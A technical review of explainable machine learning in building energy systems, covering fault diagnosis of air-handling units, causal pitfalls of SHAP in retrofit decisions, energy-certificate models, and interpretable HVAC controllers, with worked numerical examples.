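Meas, Machlev and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults*, did ask engineers to judge their explanations. Their data came from one air-handling unit in an Estonian shopping mall, recorded every 15 minutes from February 2020 to March 2021. The model had 13 inputs, ten of them measurements or control signals and three calculated from those, such as the efficiency of the heat recovery. An HVAC (heating, ventilation and air conditioning) engineer labelled the faults. There were 20,925 normal samples and five types of fault:

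| Fault | Samples | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Fan pressure sensor malfunction | 894 | 0.998 |
| Heat recovery not working | 1,146 | 0.997 |
| Heating valve leaking | 794 | 0.978 |
| Cooling valve stuck | 434 | 0.986 |
| Cooling valve closed when it should open | 768 | 1.000 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults that the model finds, and 1 is perfect. The scores in the table are for an XGBoost model, which reached 0.997 overall. A random forest reached 0.994, and logistic regression, which is easier to interpret, reached about 0.89.

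These results probably make the model look better than it would be in use. Meas and colleagues randomly assigned 66% of the samples to training and 34% to testing. A fault that lasts several hours produces many similar samples, and some end up in each set. The test therefore shows that the model can recognise more samples of faults in its training data, but not that it would recognise next winter's faults or those in another building. Covid restrictions during the study period also gave the ventilation unusual loads.

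When the model detected a fault, Tree SHAP scored the inputs. The software selected those with above-average scores and added any that engineers had marked as relevant to that fault. It then plotted their actual values over the previous hours and showed their percentage contributions and the probability of the fault. In one example, the heating valve was closed but leaking, so the air still warmed up as it passed the heating coil. This temperature rise contributed 50% to the prediction, and the low speed of the heat recovery wheel contributed 27%. An engineer can follow this reasoning without knowing about decision trees.

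The published procedure gives Tree SHAP the model but no background data, so by default the software builds its reference from the training records that went down each branch of the trees. Meas and colleagues had removed many normal samples from the training data to balance the classes, so the reference was probably a mixture of normal and faulty operation. One of the engineers asked to see a fault-free sample for comparison. Such a sample would also have been a more useful reference for the scores.

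### What seven engineers could judge

Before designing the display, Meas and colleagues asked seven HVAC engineers what an explanation should contain. In the resulting requirements, showing only the relevant variables was critical, showing a short history of the fault was important, and showing how much each input contributed, which SHAP calculates, was optional. Two engineers wanted to know what the fault would cost.

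The same seven then judged three displays for two of the faults. Their average ratings were:

| | Standard SHAP plot of one sample | Standard SHAP plot over time | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the sensor fault (1 to 5) | 3.00 | 2.71 | 3.71 |
| Explanation of the valve leak (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 2.28 | 4.71 |
| Satisfaction, sensor fault | 5.71 | 6.57 | 9.00 |
| Satisfaction, valve leak | 5.71 | 5.85 | 7.85 |

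The engineers' comments are at least as informative as the ratings. One noted that the warming in the valve example might not come from a leak, because the temperature sensors might not be directly before and after the coil. Another thought that fan pressure should count for more in the explanation of the sensor fault, where it contributed only 13%, compared with 68% for fan speed. But the control system uses the pressure reading to set the fan speed, so a faulty sensor disturbs both, and the model could recognise the fault mainly from the speed. The scores could therefore be faithful to the model even if the engineer is right about the cause.

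A panel of seven can find problems like these, since it takes only one engineer to notice a badly placed sensor. It can also detect a very strong preference. If engineers in general had no preference between two displays, all seven would choose the new one less than 1% of the time. But at least five of the seven would choose it 23% of the time, so a 5–2 result would be weak evidence of a preference. For the sensor fault, the new display's average rating was 0.71 higher than that of the plot of one sample, a total difference of five points across seven people.

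Small panels also often miss uncommon misunderstandings. If one engineer in ten would misread a display, a panel of seven has a 48% chance of including none of them. This panel had also helped to set the requirements, and apparently saw the new display last, after two other explanations of the same type of fault. Finally, the engineers rated explanations of real faults, so their ratings cannot show whether the display would help them reject a false alarm, which is one of the main reasons for having an explanation.

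### Fault diagnosis under changing conditions

More recent work does more to test models outside their training conditions. In a 2025 study of chiller faults, Chen and colleagues used transfer learning to adapt a neural network from one set of operating conditions to another. The network was 97.01% accurate overall, and more accurate for faults in single components than for faults of the whole system. Two methods of adapting it improved accuracy under new conditions by 25% over the baseline models: continuing to train it on data from the new conditions, and training it to rely on patterns common to both sets of conditions.

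Chen and colleagues also compared SHAP with two other attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the network's output and divides it among the units in each earlier layer until it reaches the inputs. Integrated gradients moves the inputs gradually from a reference to their actual values and adds up the effect of each one along the way:

score of input i = (actual value − reference value) × average gradient along the path.

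In the heating example, integrated gradients attributes 15 kW to each input for the change from 1,000 square metres and 10 K to 2,000 square metres and 20 K, as SHAP does. If the reference is instead 2,000 square metres and 10 K, it attributes 20 kW to temperature and none to area, so its results also depend on the reference.

All three methods consistently identified inputs that made physical sense for the faults, and Chen and colleagues checked the results in ten randomised trials. The adapted models also still relied on physically meaningful inputs. These results are better evidence than a single SHAP plot because they are less likely to be an accident of one algorithm or one training run. But the three methods are not fully independent. Lundberg and Lee showed that layer-wise relevance propagation belongs to the same mathematical family as SHAP, and all three methods can share a poor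 choice of reference.

Few fault-diagnosis studies give other researchers enough information to repeat them. *Reproducibility of machine learning-based fault detection and diagnosis for HVAC systems* (Mukhtar, Hadwiger and colleagues, 2025) examined 65 conference papers from the previous decade. Two reviewers checked each paper against a list of details about its data, methods and experiments. On average, the papers gave 32% of these details, and none gave all of them. Only two linked to their code, and one of the links was broken. Trade secrets probably do not explain this, because the 43 papers with only university authors were no better documented than the rest.

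The tests in these papers were often weak too. Mukhtar and colleagues found that 34% of the papers used a single split between training and test data, which is unreliable for sequential readings if the split is random. Only 5% reported an out-of-sample test on data kept out of both training and validation. Mukhtar and colleagues did not rerun any models, so their review does not show how many results are wrong.

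Missing information is an even bigger problem for explanations than for accuracy figures. To recalculate a SHAP score, another engineer needs the trained model, the case, the background data and the method of filling in missing inputs. A buyer of fault-diagnosis software can ask the vendor for all four, or at least for permission to rerun the explanation with a fault-free reference from the buyer's own plant.

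## From an important input to the effect of a retrofit

An owner choosing a retrofit wants to know how much energy the same home would use after the work. Feature attribution instead compares a model's predictions for different inputs. The difference between those predictions can be far from the retrofit's effect on energy use, even when the model is accurate and the attribution scores are faithful to the model.

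### Old homes, new homes and triple glazing

Suppose the homes in a city use these amounts of energy, in kWh per square metre a year:

| | Double glazing | Triple glazing |
|---|---|---|
| Old homes | 200 | 190 |
| New homes | 80 | 70 |

Suppose also that 80% of the double-glazed homes are old and 80% of the triple-glazed homes are new. The averages are then

double glazing: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 80 = 176

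triple glazing: 0.2 × 190 + 0.8 × 70 = 94.

Among homes of the same age, triple glazing saves only 10 kWh per square metre. It appears to save 82 when age is ignored, because newer homes are more likely to have triple glazing and also have better walls and roofs. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (Graham, 2022) argues that engineering interventions are often not assigned at random. Confounding is therefore common in engineering data.

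A model whose only input is the type of glazing will predict 176 for double glazing and 94 for triple. If the two types are equally common, the average prediction is 135, and SHAP gives double glazing a score of +41 and triple glazing −41. These scores are faithful to the model, but the owner of an old home who replaces double glazing with triple will save 10, not the 82 that separates the two scores.

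Adding age to the model helps, but the SHAP scores depend on how the software treats correlated inputs. If the calculation breaks the correlation between age and glazing, the scores for a new home are +5 for double glazing and −5 for triple, a difference of 10. If it preserves the correlation, they are +24.5 and −21.5, a difference of 46. The model predicts correctly for all four groups of homes in both cases.

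### Causal diagrams and adjustment

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The diagram for this city has arrows from age to glazing, from age to energy use and from glazing to energy use. Glazing and energy use are therefore connected in two ways, directly and through their common cause, age. To estimate the effect of glazing, an analyst has to remove the connection through age.

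One way to do this is adjustment. The analyst compares homes of the same age and then averages the differences, weighting each age group by its share of all homes. Half of the homes in the example are old, so the effect of triple glazing is

0.5 × (190 − 200) + 0.5 × (70 − 80) = −10 kWh per square metre.

Homes differ in many ways besides age, so an analyst may find few pairs that match on everything. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues describe an alternative called double machine learning in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. One model predicts a home's glazing from the confounders, and another predicts its energy use from them. The analyst then checks whether homes with more triple glazing than predicted use less energy than predicted.

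In the example, 20% of old homes have triple glazing, and old homes use 198 on average. If triple glazing counts as 1 and its absence as 0, an old home with triple glazing is 0.8 above the expected value (1 − 0.2) and uses 8 less energy than expected (190 − 198). Dividing −8 by 0.8 gives −10 again.

Dillon and colleagues, including SHAP co-developer Scott Lundberg, demonstrate the problem with simulated data on software subscriptions, where the true effects are known. SHAP showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. Bugs actually made renewal less likely, but customers who needed the product used it more, reported more bugs and renewed more often. Advertising had no effect on renewal, yet it was one of the model's most important inputs because it was correlated with factors that did. Double machine learning correctly found no evidence that advertising worked, because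 the data included all the confounders for advertising. It could not have estimated the effect of bugs correctly without a measure of how much each customer needed the product.

If owners who buy triple glazing also keep their thermostats lower, an analyst without thermostat data cannot separate the two effects on energy use, however many homes are in the dataset.

Adjusting for every available variable is not a safe alternative, because the wrong adjustment can introduce bias or make it worse, as Pan, Favero and colleagues (2026) warn building researchers in *Stop adjusting for anything*. For example, an energy rating depends on both the windows and the walls. Among homes with the same rating, those with triple glazing will tend to have worse walls, because otherwise their ratings would be higher. An analyst who adjusts for the rating could therefore conclude that triple glazing saves no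 energy.

### When better insulation seemed to raise heating use

In *Using causal inference to avoid fallouts in data-driven parametric analysis*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed how an accurate model can lead to bad design advice. They wanted to compare three insulation standards and three heating systems for a four-storey building in Regensburg, Germany. They simulated 918 variations of an office building in EnergyPlus and trained four types of model to predict annual heating use per square metre.

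With all the inputs, the models predicted that better insulation would reduce heating use, as expected. Chen and colleagues then kept only the inputs that architects and engineers usually consider, such as floor area, volume, window sizes and the heating setpoint, along with the insulation standard and heating system. The models were nearly as accurate as before, but the predicted differences between insulation standards almost disappeared or reversed, so a higher standard could appear to increase heating use for the same heating system. Even the neural network, with an R² of 0.94, showed this reversal.

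The important missing input was construction area, the percentage of floor area taken up by walls, columns and other structure. Adding it to the shorter list restored the expected trend. The R² values, from five-fold cross-validation, gave little warning of the problem:

| Model | All inputs | Shorter list | Shorter list plus construction area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
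| Support vector regression | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Neural network | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| NGBoost | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

NGBoost, a gradient boosting method that also estimates its own uncertainty, did give one warning. Its uncertainty increased sharply with the shorter list.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues used an algorithm that searches data for a plausible causal diagram, then corrected some of the arrows by hand. Better insulation usually means thicker walls, which increase the construction area. Construction area makes up a smaller percentage of a larger building, because walls do not thicken as a building grows. Chen and colleagues concluded that leaving out construction area had created a misleading connection between insulation and heating use through the building's area and volume.

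The correction worked, but this explanation is not entirely convincing. Age affects which glazing a home has, whereas construction area is partly a result of the insulation. Leaving out a variable that a measure affects does not normally bias an estimate of the measure's total effect. Including construction area gives the effect of better insulation with that area held fixed, but most owners would want to know the total effect.

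The reversal may have occurred because insulation and building size were correlated in the 918 samples. The models may also have been too imprecise to detect a small effect. The standards differed only modestly, with heat loss through exterior walls falling from 0.21 to 0.15 watts per square metre per kelvin, while heating use across the samples ranged from 14.6 to 327.1 kWh per square metre. Chen and colleagues judged the correction by its agreement with the full models and with engineering knowledge. Simulating the Regensburg building at each standard would be a more direct test.

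### Models that predict energy certificates

Many retrofit models predict the score on an energy performance certificate. In the UK, an assessor records a home's construction and heating system, and software estimates its annual energy cost under standard assumptions about the occupants. For all but the least efficient homes, the Standard Assessment Procedure (SAP, unrelated to SHAP) converts that cost to a score as follows:

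cost factor = d × annual cost / (floor area + 45)

score = 100 − 16.21 × cost factor

where d is a constant that adjusts for energy prices. If d is 0.36, a 75-square-metre flat with an estimated cost of £800 has a cost factor of 2.4 and a score of 61. Reducing the cost by £100 would raise the score to 66. The calculation does not use meter readings.

A model that predicts this score from the assessor's records therefore learns to reproduce a formula. A high R² would show that it does this accurately, and SHAP scores would show which inputs matter in the formula, but neither would show how much energy the home uses.

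*Gated Multimodal Learning for Interpretable Property Energy Performance Prediction* (Bai, Tsion and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, trained on 124,990 properties in Westminster, London. The model combines certificate data, assessors' written descriptions and the shapes of buildings on maps. It reproduces the formulas imperfectly, with an R² of 0.757 for the SAP score and 0.748 for a second score based on carbon emissions. This is probably in part because the public records omit some of the details assessors entered.

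Among the tabular inputs, SHAP ranked main fuel, built form (such as detached or terraced) and construction age highest. Fuel probably matters partly because the SAP score is based on cost, and electricity costs more per kWh than gas. A change in energy prices could alter the ranking even if the homes stayed the same.

Solar panels had almost no importance. Bai and colleagues attribute this largely to outdated records, since most properties have a recorded value of zero and certificates often predate recent installations. But an old certificate's score was also calculated without the panels, so the record and the score still match. Outdated records mainly make panels rarer in the data, and rarity alone can make their importance low.

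Suppose panels add 10 points to a score and 1% of homes have them. In a simple additive model, SHAP gives panels a score of +9.9 in homes that have them and −0.1 in the others. The average size of these scores, which is the usual measure of global importance, is

0.01 × 9.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.2 points.

If half the homes had panels, the average would be 5 points. Installing panels adds 10 points in both cases, so a council that dropped solar because of its low importance could be rejecting an effective measure.

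Bai and colleagues also changed the recorded walls, roofs and windows to represent retrofits and ran the model again:

| Retrofit | Properties | Average gain in SAP score | Average cost saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof insulation | 22,082 | 12.01 | £497 |
| Wall insulation | 100,701 | 4.64 | £176 |
| Window glazing | 48,788 | 3.07 | £111 |

Bai and colleagues calculated the savings by running the SAP formula backwards from the predicted scores, so these are not reductions in actual bills. The gain from glazing is smaller than the model's average error of 4.03 points for a single home, although random errors would mostly cancel over 48,788 properties. They state that their projections are neither physical simulations nor causal estimates. The ranking may still help a council decide which homes to survey first.

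### A high R² from simulated homes

The XGBoost model in *Interpretable data driven models for energy performance assessment in residential buildings* predicts the results of EnergyPlus simulations, not certificate scores or metered energy. The researchers trained and tested it on more than 8,000 simulated UK homes, with standard assumptions about occupants, and it has an R² of 0.982. An earlier model by some of the same researchers, trained on certificate data, had an R² of about 0.82. They reasonably attribute the improvement to more consistent data, but the new R² measures how well the model imitates EnergyPlus, and its accuracy for real homes is unknown.

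Confounding is much less of a problem in the simulated data than in records of real homes. The researchers chose the simulated homes by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples across the range of each input and normally leaves the inputs almost uncorrelated. The SHAP scores are therefore a better guide to what would happen in the simulation if an input changed.

The ranking depends on the ranges the researchers chose. Air leakage, heating system and thermostat setting had the largest effects, up to 50 or 60 kWh per square metre in some homes, compared with 10 to 20 for the insulation of walls, roofs, floors and windows. The researchers suggest that sealing leaks may often save at least as much as adding insulation. But their four example homes ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 air changes per hour, and a home already at 0.4 would gain little from sealing.

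One of the four, a semi-detached house in Birmingham, loses 1.452 watts per square metre of roof for each kelvin of temperature difference. Suppose insulation reduces this to 0.2, and the house is on average 10 K warmer than the outdoor air for 5,000 hours a year. The saving is

(1.452 − 0.2) × 10 × 5,000 / 1,000 = 63 kWh per square metre of roof,

or about 31 kWh per square metre of floor if the house has two storeys. This is well above the typical range for insulation, so the owner would do better to look at the roof than at the general ranking.

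### Certificates and meters

Certificates do not closely match metered energy use, which limits the usefulness of a model that imitates the rating formula. Slides from an Oxford Energy Network seminar (2025) summarise a study of gas-heated British homes without solar panels or electric cars. For homes in the two worst bands, F and G, the certificates predicted 50% more energy use than the meters recorded. Metered use differed little between bands C and G.

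According to the Smart Energy Research Lab's *SERL paper examines EPC ratings gap*, occupant behaviour, such as careful heating in inefficient homes, does not explain the discrepancy, because the same pattern remained in a subset of homes that the researchers examined separately. The Better Buildings Partnership found a similar problem in offices, with a very weak correlation between its members' certificates and their actual energy use per unit of floor area.

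The gap between certificate and metered energy use can inflate an estimated saving. Suppose a G-rated home has a certificate figure of 300 kWh per square metre but uses 200. If a retrofit halves both figures, the saving estimated from the certificate is 150 kWh per square metre, while the metered saving is 100.

Metered use is similar across bands C to G, but upgrading a G-rated home may still save energy. Homes in different bands also differ in size, age and occupants, which may confound the comparison between bands too.

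The rating method is also due to change. National Sustainability News' *EPCs inaccurate and need updating* reports that the UK government has investigated the gap using smart-meter data, temperature monitoring and surveys from more than 1,100 homes, partly to help develop a replacement called the Home Energy Model. Models trained on the present scores will then need retraining, even though the homes will be the same.

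### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would alter a prediction. For a home with a predicted score of 66, it might be "with an insulated roof, the predicted score would be 70", which would move the home from band D to band C. The software usually looks for the smallest such change:

minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to f(x′) ≥ 69

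where x is the home's actual inputs, x′ is the changed inputs, f is the model and 69 is the lowest score in band C. Developers can exclude changes that nobody can make, such as a later construction date.

A counterfactual explanation looks more like retrofit advice than a list of SHAP scores does, but it has the same weakness. For the model whose only input is the type of glazing, the counterfactual would be "with triple glazing, this home would use 94 instead of 176". This correctly describes the model, but an old home with triple glazing would actually use about 190.

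The software also has to change any other inputs that the retrofit would affect. Replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump changes the fuel, and often the electricity tariff and the temperature of the water in the radiators. If the software changes only the heating system, the inputs may describe a home that could not exist. A causal diagram shows which inputs the retrofit would change.

The analyst also needs to account for what makes a particular home unusual. Suppose an old double-glazed home uses 215 kWh per square metre, 15 more than others of its type. If the extra 15 comes from long showers, it will remain after the new windows go in, and the home will use 190 + 15 = 205. If it comes from draughty window frames, new windows may remove it. The model cannot distinguish these cases without more information. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) makes the general point that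 comparisons between what happened and what would have happened depend on explicit assumptions.

### Evidence for a retrofit decision

Simulation is usually the best place to start, because an engineer can change the windows and leave the rest of the building alone. Even a short calculation can rule out the misleading figure in the glazing example. Suppose a home with 100 square metres of floor has 20 square metres of windows, and triple glazing reduces their heat loss by 1 watt per square metre per kelvin. Over 5,000 hours at an average difference of 10 K, the saving is

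20 × 1 × 10 × 5,000 / 1,000 = 1,000 kWh,

or 10 kWh per square metre of floor, ignoring boiler losses and any change in solar heat. To save 82, the new windows would have to reduce heat loss by about 8 watts per square metre per kelvin. Even single glazing loses only 5 or 6.

A full simulation can include sunshine, ventilation and heating schedules. Before testing any retrofit, the engineer can compare the simulated energy use with past bills, which can reveal some wrong guesses about the existing insulation or thermostat settings.

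In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which homes receive the retrofit first. Old and new homes, and careful and careless occupants, are then likely to be spread fairly evenly between the homes retrofitted first and the rest, even if nobody has recorded these differences. A council that can afford to retrofit only half of the eligible homes this year could choose them by lottery and use the others for comparison.

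Before-and-after measurement compares each home with itself, so the home's age cannot explain the change. Weather, occupancy and energy prices still can, so a comparison group is useful. If energy use falls by 25 kWh per square metre in homes with new windows, and by 15 in similar homes without them because gas became more expensive, the estimated effect of the windows is 10 kWh per square metre. This assumes that energy use would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new windows, which is less certain if owners chose whether to replace their windows.

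*Data-Driven Decision Support for Smart and Efficient Building Energy Retrofits* (2024) describes a retrofit process that uses simulation to compare the options and monitoring afterwards to verify the savings. It reports heating savings of 15.7%, 15.4% and 9.3% at three schools, so results from one building are only a rough guide to another.

Combining a trial with before-and-after measurement can make a small study's estimate much more precise. Suppose a council installs triple glazing in 50 homes chosen by lottery, compares their energy use with that of 50 others and finds a saving of 10 kWh per square metre. If the standard deviation between homes is 60 kWh per square metre, the 95% confidence interval runs from −14 to 34, and the council cannot tell whether the windows saved anything. If it instead compares the two groups' changes since the previous year, and the standard deviation of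 those changes is only 20, the interval narrows to between 2 and 18.

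## Explaining what an automatic controller does

In a simulation of an August afternoon in Tucson, Arizona, a controller lowered an office's cooling setpoint from 26 to 25 °C although the office was empty. An operator who noticed this would probably want to know why. Operators cannot check every setpoint in advance, so they need explanations mainly when something looks odd.

### Predictive control

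Model predictive control chooses settings by predicting their consequences. At each step, the software compares several plans for the next few hours, picks the best and applies only its first setting. It then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

The Tucson controller comes from Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems*. Every hour, it chose setpoints for the next two hours, in whole degrees from 22 to 26 °C, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible plans. Two neural networks predicted the room temperature and the cooling power for each plan, and the controller picked the plan with the lowest cost:

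cost = P₁ + P₂ + penalties

P₁ and P₂ are the cooling power in watts in the first and second hour. If the power in either hour exceeds that hour's limit, the penalty is the square of the excess. The limit is normally 5,000 W, which the room's cooling rarely reaches, but it falls to between 750 and 1,750 W when the grid needs customers to use less.

At 3 pm on 1 August, the controller had information about a coming limit of 1,311 W in the second hour. With a setpoint of 25 °C followed by 26 °C, the networks predicted 2,175 W and then 830 W, a cost of 3,005 with no penalty. Suppose that staying at 26 °C throughout would have needed 1,500 W and then 1,400 W. This plan uses less energy, but it exceeds the second limit by 89 W, so its cost is

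1,500 + 1,400 + 89² = 10,821.

An operator can understand the decision from four facts: the forecast for the chosen plan, the objective (the cost formula), the active constraint (the limit of 1,311 W) and the rejected alternative (staying at 26 °C). The operator also needs to know whether the limit is hard or soft. *DataCenterGym* (2026), a simulator for data-centre scheduling, distinguishes hard limits, which a plan may never break, from soft limits, which it may break but with a penalty. The power limit in Tucson is soft, so exceeding it could be a deliberate choice rather than a fault.

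Some controllers have too many possible plans to compare them all, so they compare a random sample. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) ran such a controller ten times through the same simulated day. At one time step, it had more than a 10% chance of setting the heating to 22 °C and more than a 10% chance of setting it to 15 °C. The weather was identical in every run, so it could not explain the difference.

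### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, every action that the software tries earns a reward, and training adjusts the policy, the rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, trained a heat-pump controller with the reward

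−(increase in discomfort + 100 × electricity cost).

The controller used the hour, the room and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature to choose one of five power levels.

A policy learned from rewards may contain no forecast that an operator could inspect. It might choose high power at 5 am because that earned a good reward in training, without predicting the room temperature at 7 am. The operator can read the objective from the reward formula. This type of controller also estimates the future reward for each of the five power levels, which ranks them but does not give the temperature or bill that each would produce. Discomfort only reduces the reward, so there is no active constraint to report.

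### A model that got heating backwards

A predictive controller's forecast is only useful if its model has learned the right relationships. *Interpretable Data-Driven Model Predictive Control of Building Energy Systems using SHAP* (Henkel, Kasperski and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the models have learned them for a simulated house in Brussels. The 192-square-metre house has underfloor heating and a heat pump, and is home to a family of five. One neural network predicted the change in room temperature and another the heat pump's electricity use.

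The researchers trained one pair of networks on two weeks of January data from the house's ordinary controller, which kept the temperature fairly steady. They trained a second pair on the same two weeks with random setpoints within the comfort range. SHAP showed that a higher current heat pump setting wrongly lowered the first temperature network's predicted change in temperature. The time of day also affected this network's predictions more than the heat pump did. The first electricity network predicted low use when the rooms were cold, probably because the ordinary controller lowered the setpoint when the family was out. Henkel and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to imitate the ordinary controller. In the second pair, the heat pump's effect on temperature had the right sign but was small.

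Each version then controlled the house for two weeks in January and two weeks in late April and early May. In January, both reduced electricity costs but caused slightly more discomfort than the ordinary controller, and the second version did better. In spring, only the second version reduced costs. The time inputs had low SHAP scores in the second temperature network, and removing them improved control in spring but made little difference in January. Henkel and colleagues plot these results but don't state the exact savings.

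Surprisingly, the first version produced savings even though it had the effect of heating backwards. Its temperature network also received the heat pump's two previous settings and may have learned their delayed effect correctly, which could explain the savings.

Most of the improvement came from better training data, not from SHAP. The researchers already knew from earlier work that the second version controlled the house better, and SHAP helped them explain why and choose which inputs to remove. They used the second data set as SHAP's background data for both pairs, so the SHAP results for the first pair partly reflect conditions absent from its training.

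An engineer can find the same fault more simply with a sensitivity test, by raising only the heat-pump setting in the model and checking whether the predicted temperature rises. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports similar tests on controllers for two chiller plants. Google, its AI company DeepMind and Trane, a building-controls supplier, collaborated on the work. The early networks had small prediction errors, but their predictions often did not depend on the controller's actions at all, because the old rules had rarely varied those actions in the training data.

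The engineers wrote down a few dozen relationships they expected from experience and past data, for example that two chillers use more power than one at low load. They tested whether the network's predictions matched these relationships. A combined score on the tests became the main factor in deciding whether to use a new model, and the engineers sometimes accepted larger prediction errors to get a better score.

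### Imitating a controller with a decision tree

If a controller is too complex to read, an engineer can train a decision tree to imitate it. An and colleagues did this in a simulated five-zone building, for a controller that samples plans at random. They took historical records of room temperature, weather and occupancy and added small random changes to them so that the tree would also cover slightly different situations. For each situation, they ran the controller many times and recorded its most frequent choice.

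A standard algorithm then built the tree. It finds the yes-or-no question (such as "Is the room below 19 °C?") that best separates situations with different setpoints, then repeats the search within each branch. Each branch ends in a leaf that holds one setpoint.

Software can check every leaf because each one covers a known range of inputs. An and colleagues required a setpoint above the room temperature when the room was too cold, and below it when the room was too warm. All 599 leaves of the Pittsburgh tree passed. In the Tucson tree, 88 of 1,646 leaves failed, and the researchers changed the setpoints of those leaves to the middle of the comfort range. The check guarantees that the setpoint is on the correct side of the room temperature, but not that the heating is powerful enough to warm the room.

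For rooms that were already comfortable, An and colleagues could only estimate the risk of discomfort. In about 95% of sampled situations, the room would still be comfortable 15 minutes later. If those situations are typical, the room would leave the comfort range about twice in a ten-hour day.

An operator can follow one path through the Tucson tree, but nobody could read all 3,291 nodes. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) argue that a readable policy must be compact enough for a person to work through. They remove parts of a tree and keep each change only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not fallen unacceptably. Pruning might work well for An and colleagues' trees, whose performance stopped improving after about 100 training situations, long before the trees stopped growing.

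Van Puyvelde and colleagues limit the size of the decision tree from the start. Their method begins with one question and repeatedly extends the leaf whose decisions differ most from the original controller's. Once the trees had enough questions, they performed more like the original than balanced trees of the same size did. The researchers assume a smaller tree is easier to understand, but they did not test this with operators.

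A small decision tree can also lose most of a controller's benefit. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, studied a battery controller with data from an office building on a research campus in Karlsruhe, Germany. They chose trees over SHAP because they consider SHAP scores unstable for policies that depend on sequences of situations and actions. Their tree checks at most five conditions in a row. For example, if the battery is more than 90% full, the tree discharges it.

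| Study | Questions in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, Pittsburgh | about 600 | Saved 150 kWh in January; an earlier learned controller saved 130 kWh |
| An and colleagues, Tucson | 1,645 | Saved 72 kWh in January; the earlier controller saved 33 kWh |
| Van Puyvelde and colleagues | 3 to 31 | Larger trees nearly matched the original's combined score for cost and comfort |
| Butt and colleagues | at most 31 | Profit gain of €29; the original gained €568 |

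An and colleagues measured savings against the building's default rules. They report that their trees saved 68.4% more energy than the earlier controller and improved comfort by 14.8%. The 68.4% appears to be the average of the increases in the two cities, about 15% and 121%. The total saving across both cities rose by 37%.

The battery tree kept only 5% of the learned controller's gain. One likely reason is that the learned controller could choose any current from −60 to +60 amps, while the tree could only charge, discharge or do nothing. Butt and colleagues say the tree cannot replace the learned controller, but suggest it could replace the existing control system, which it slightly outperformed.

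The controller was also retrained without certain inputs. Removing humidity cut the gain from €568 to €33, although humidity has little direct effect on a battery. Humidity data may have helped the controller anticipate the weather, but chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the drop.

### The hours in which the tree differs

Fidelity is the share of situations in which the tree and the original controller choose the same action. At 95% fidelity, they differ in 438 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The differences hardly matter if those hours fall on mild nights, when either choice uses little energy, but if they fall on the hottest afternoons, the tree gives the wrong explanation for many of the most expensive decisions.

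The Tucson controller precooled the room before a power limit in 16 of August's 744 hours. A decision tree that never precooled but matched every other decision would agree with the controller in 728 of those hours, a fidelity of 97.8%, but an operator couldn't use it to find out why the controller was cooling an empty room.

Fidelity on past records can also be misleading if the tree will run the building. One decision that differs from the original controller's changes the next room temperature, and after a few hours the tree may encounter conditions that never occurred under that controller. An engineer should therefore let the tree control a simulated building before using it in a real one.

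If the tree replaces the original controller, as An and colleagues intended, the operator reads the rules that run the plant, so the tree's performance matters more than its fidelity to the original. If the original keeps running and the tree only explains it, the engineer should list the hours in which the two differ and how each difference affects energy use and comfort.

### Explanations written by a language model

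Zhang and Chen used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to describe the Tucson controller's decisions in words. They gave it the measurements, power limits, chosen setpoints and SHAP scores, along with a template for three cases: precooling before a limit, a coming limit without precooling, and no coming limit. GPT-3.5 identified the right case in all 744 hours. The task was easy because the template included the rules for each case, which an ordinary program could have applied with two comparisons. The researchers checked the explanations themselves for only three days.

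The explanation for 3 pm on 1 August, one of those three days, contains a serious mistake. SHAP gave direct sunshine a score of −302 W, meaning that strong sun reduced the predicted cooling power. Sunshine normally warms a room and increases the need for cooling. GPT-3.5's explanation was that solar radiation often generates renewable energy, which could offset the energy needed for cooling. But the network was predicting how much cooling the room needed, and generating electricity does not reduce that. The score should have led someone to examine the network, as the backwards heating effect did in Brussels, but the text made a possible fault sound reasonable. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a newer model might have flagged the problem.

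Zhang and Chen also asked what would happen if the operator kept the setpoint at 26 °C. The answer was that power would be higher in the second hour and penalties were possible, but it included no figures. The controller had already calculated the cost of that plan when it compared all 25 plans, so displaying the number would have been more informative.

### What Google gave its operators

In 2016, Google and DeepMind introduced software that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who checked and applied them. The operators learned some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but found the work too demanding. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google then let the software control the cooling directly.

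Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The software discards actions if its predictions of their effects are too uncertain. It checks the rest against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks them again. If the software breaks a limit, the plant switches to a neutral state, and ordinary control rules are available as a backup. Operators can take over at any time. The list does not include explanations of individual actions.

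Gamble and Gao report average savings of about 30%, but their article is a company announcement. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted an earlier Google claim of 40% for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The same paper describes a 17.9% cost reduction from predictive control at Google's data centres as rigorously documented. That controller used a linear model learned through cautious experiments, according to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), so its coefficients would be easier to inspect than a neural network's weights.

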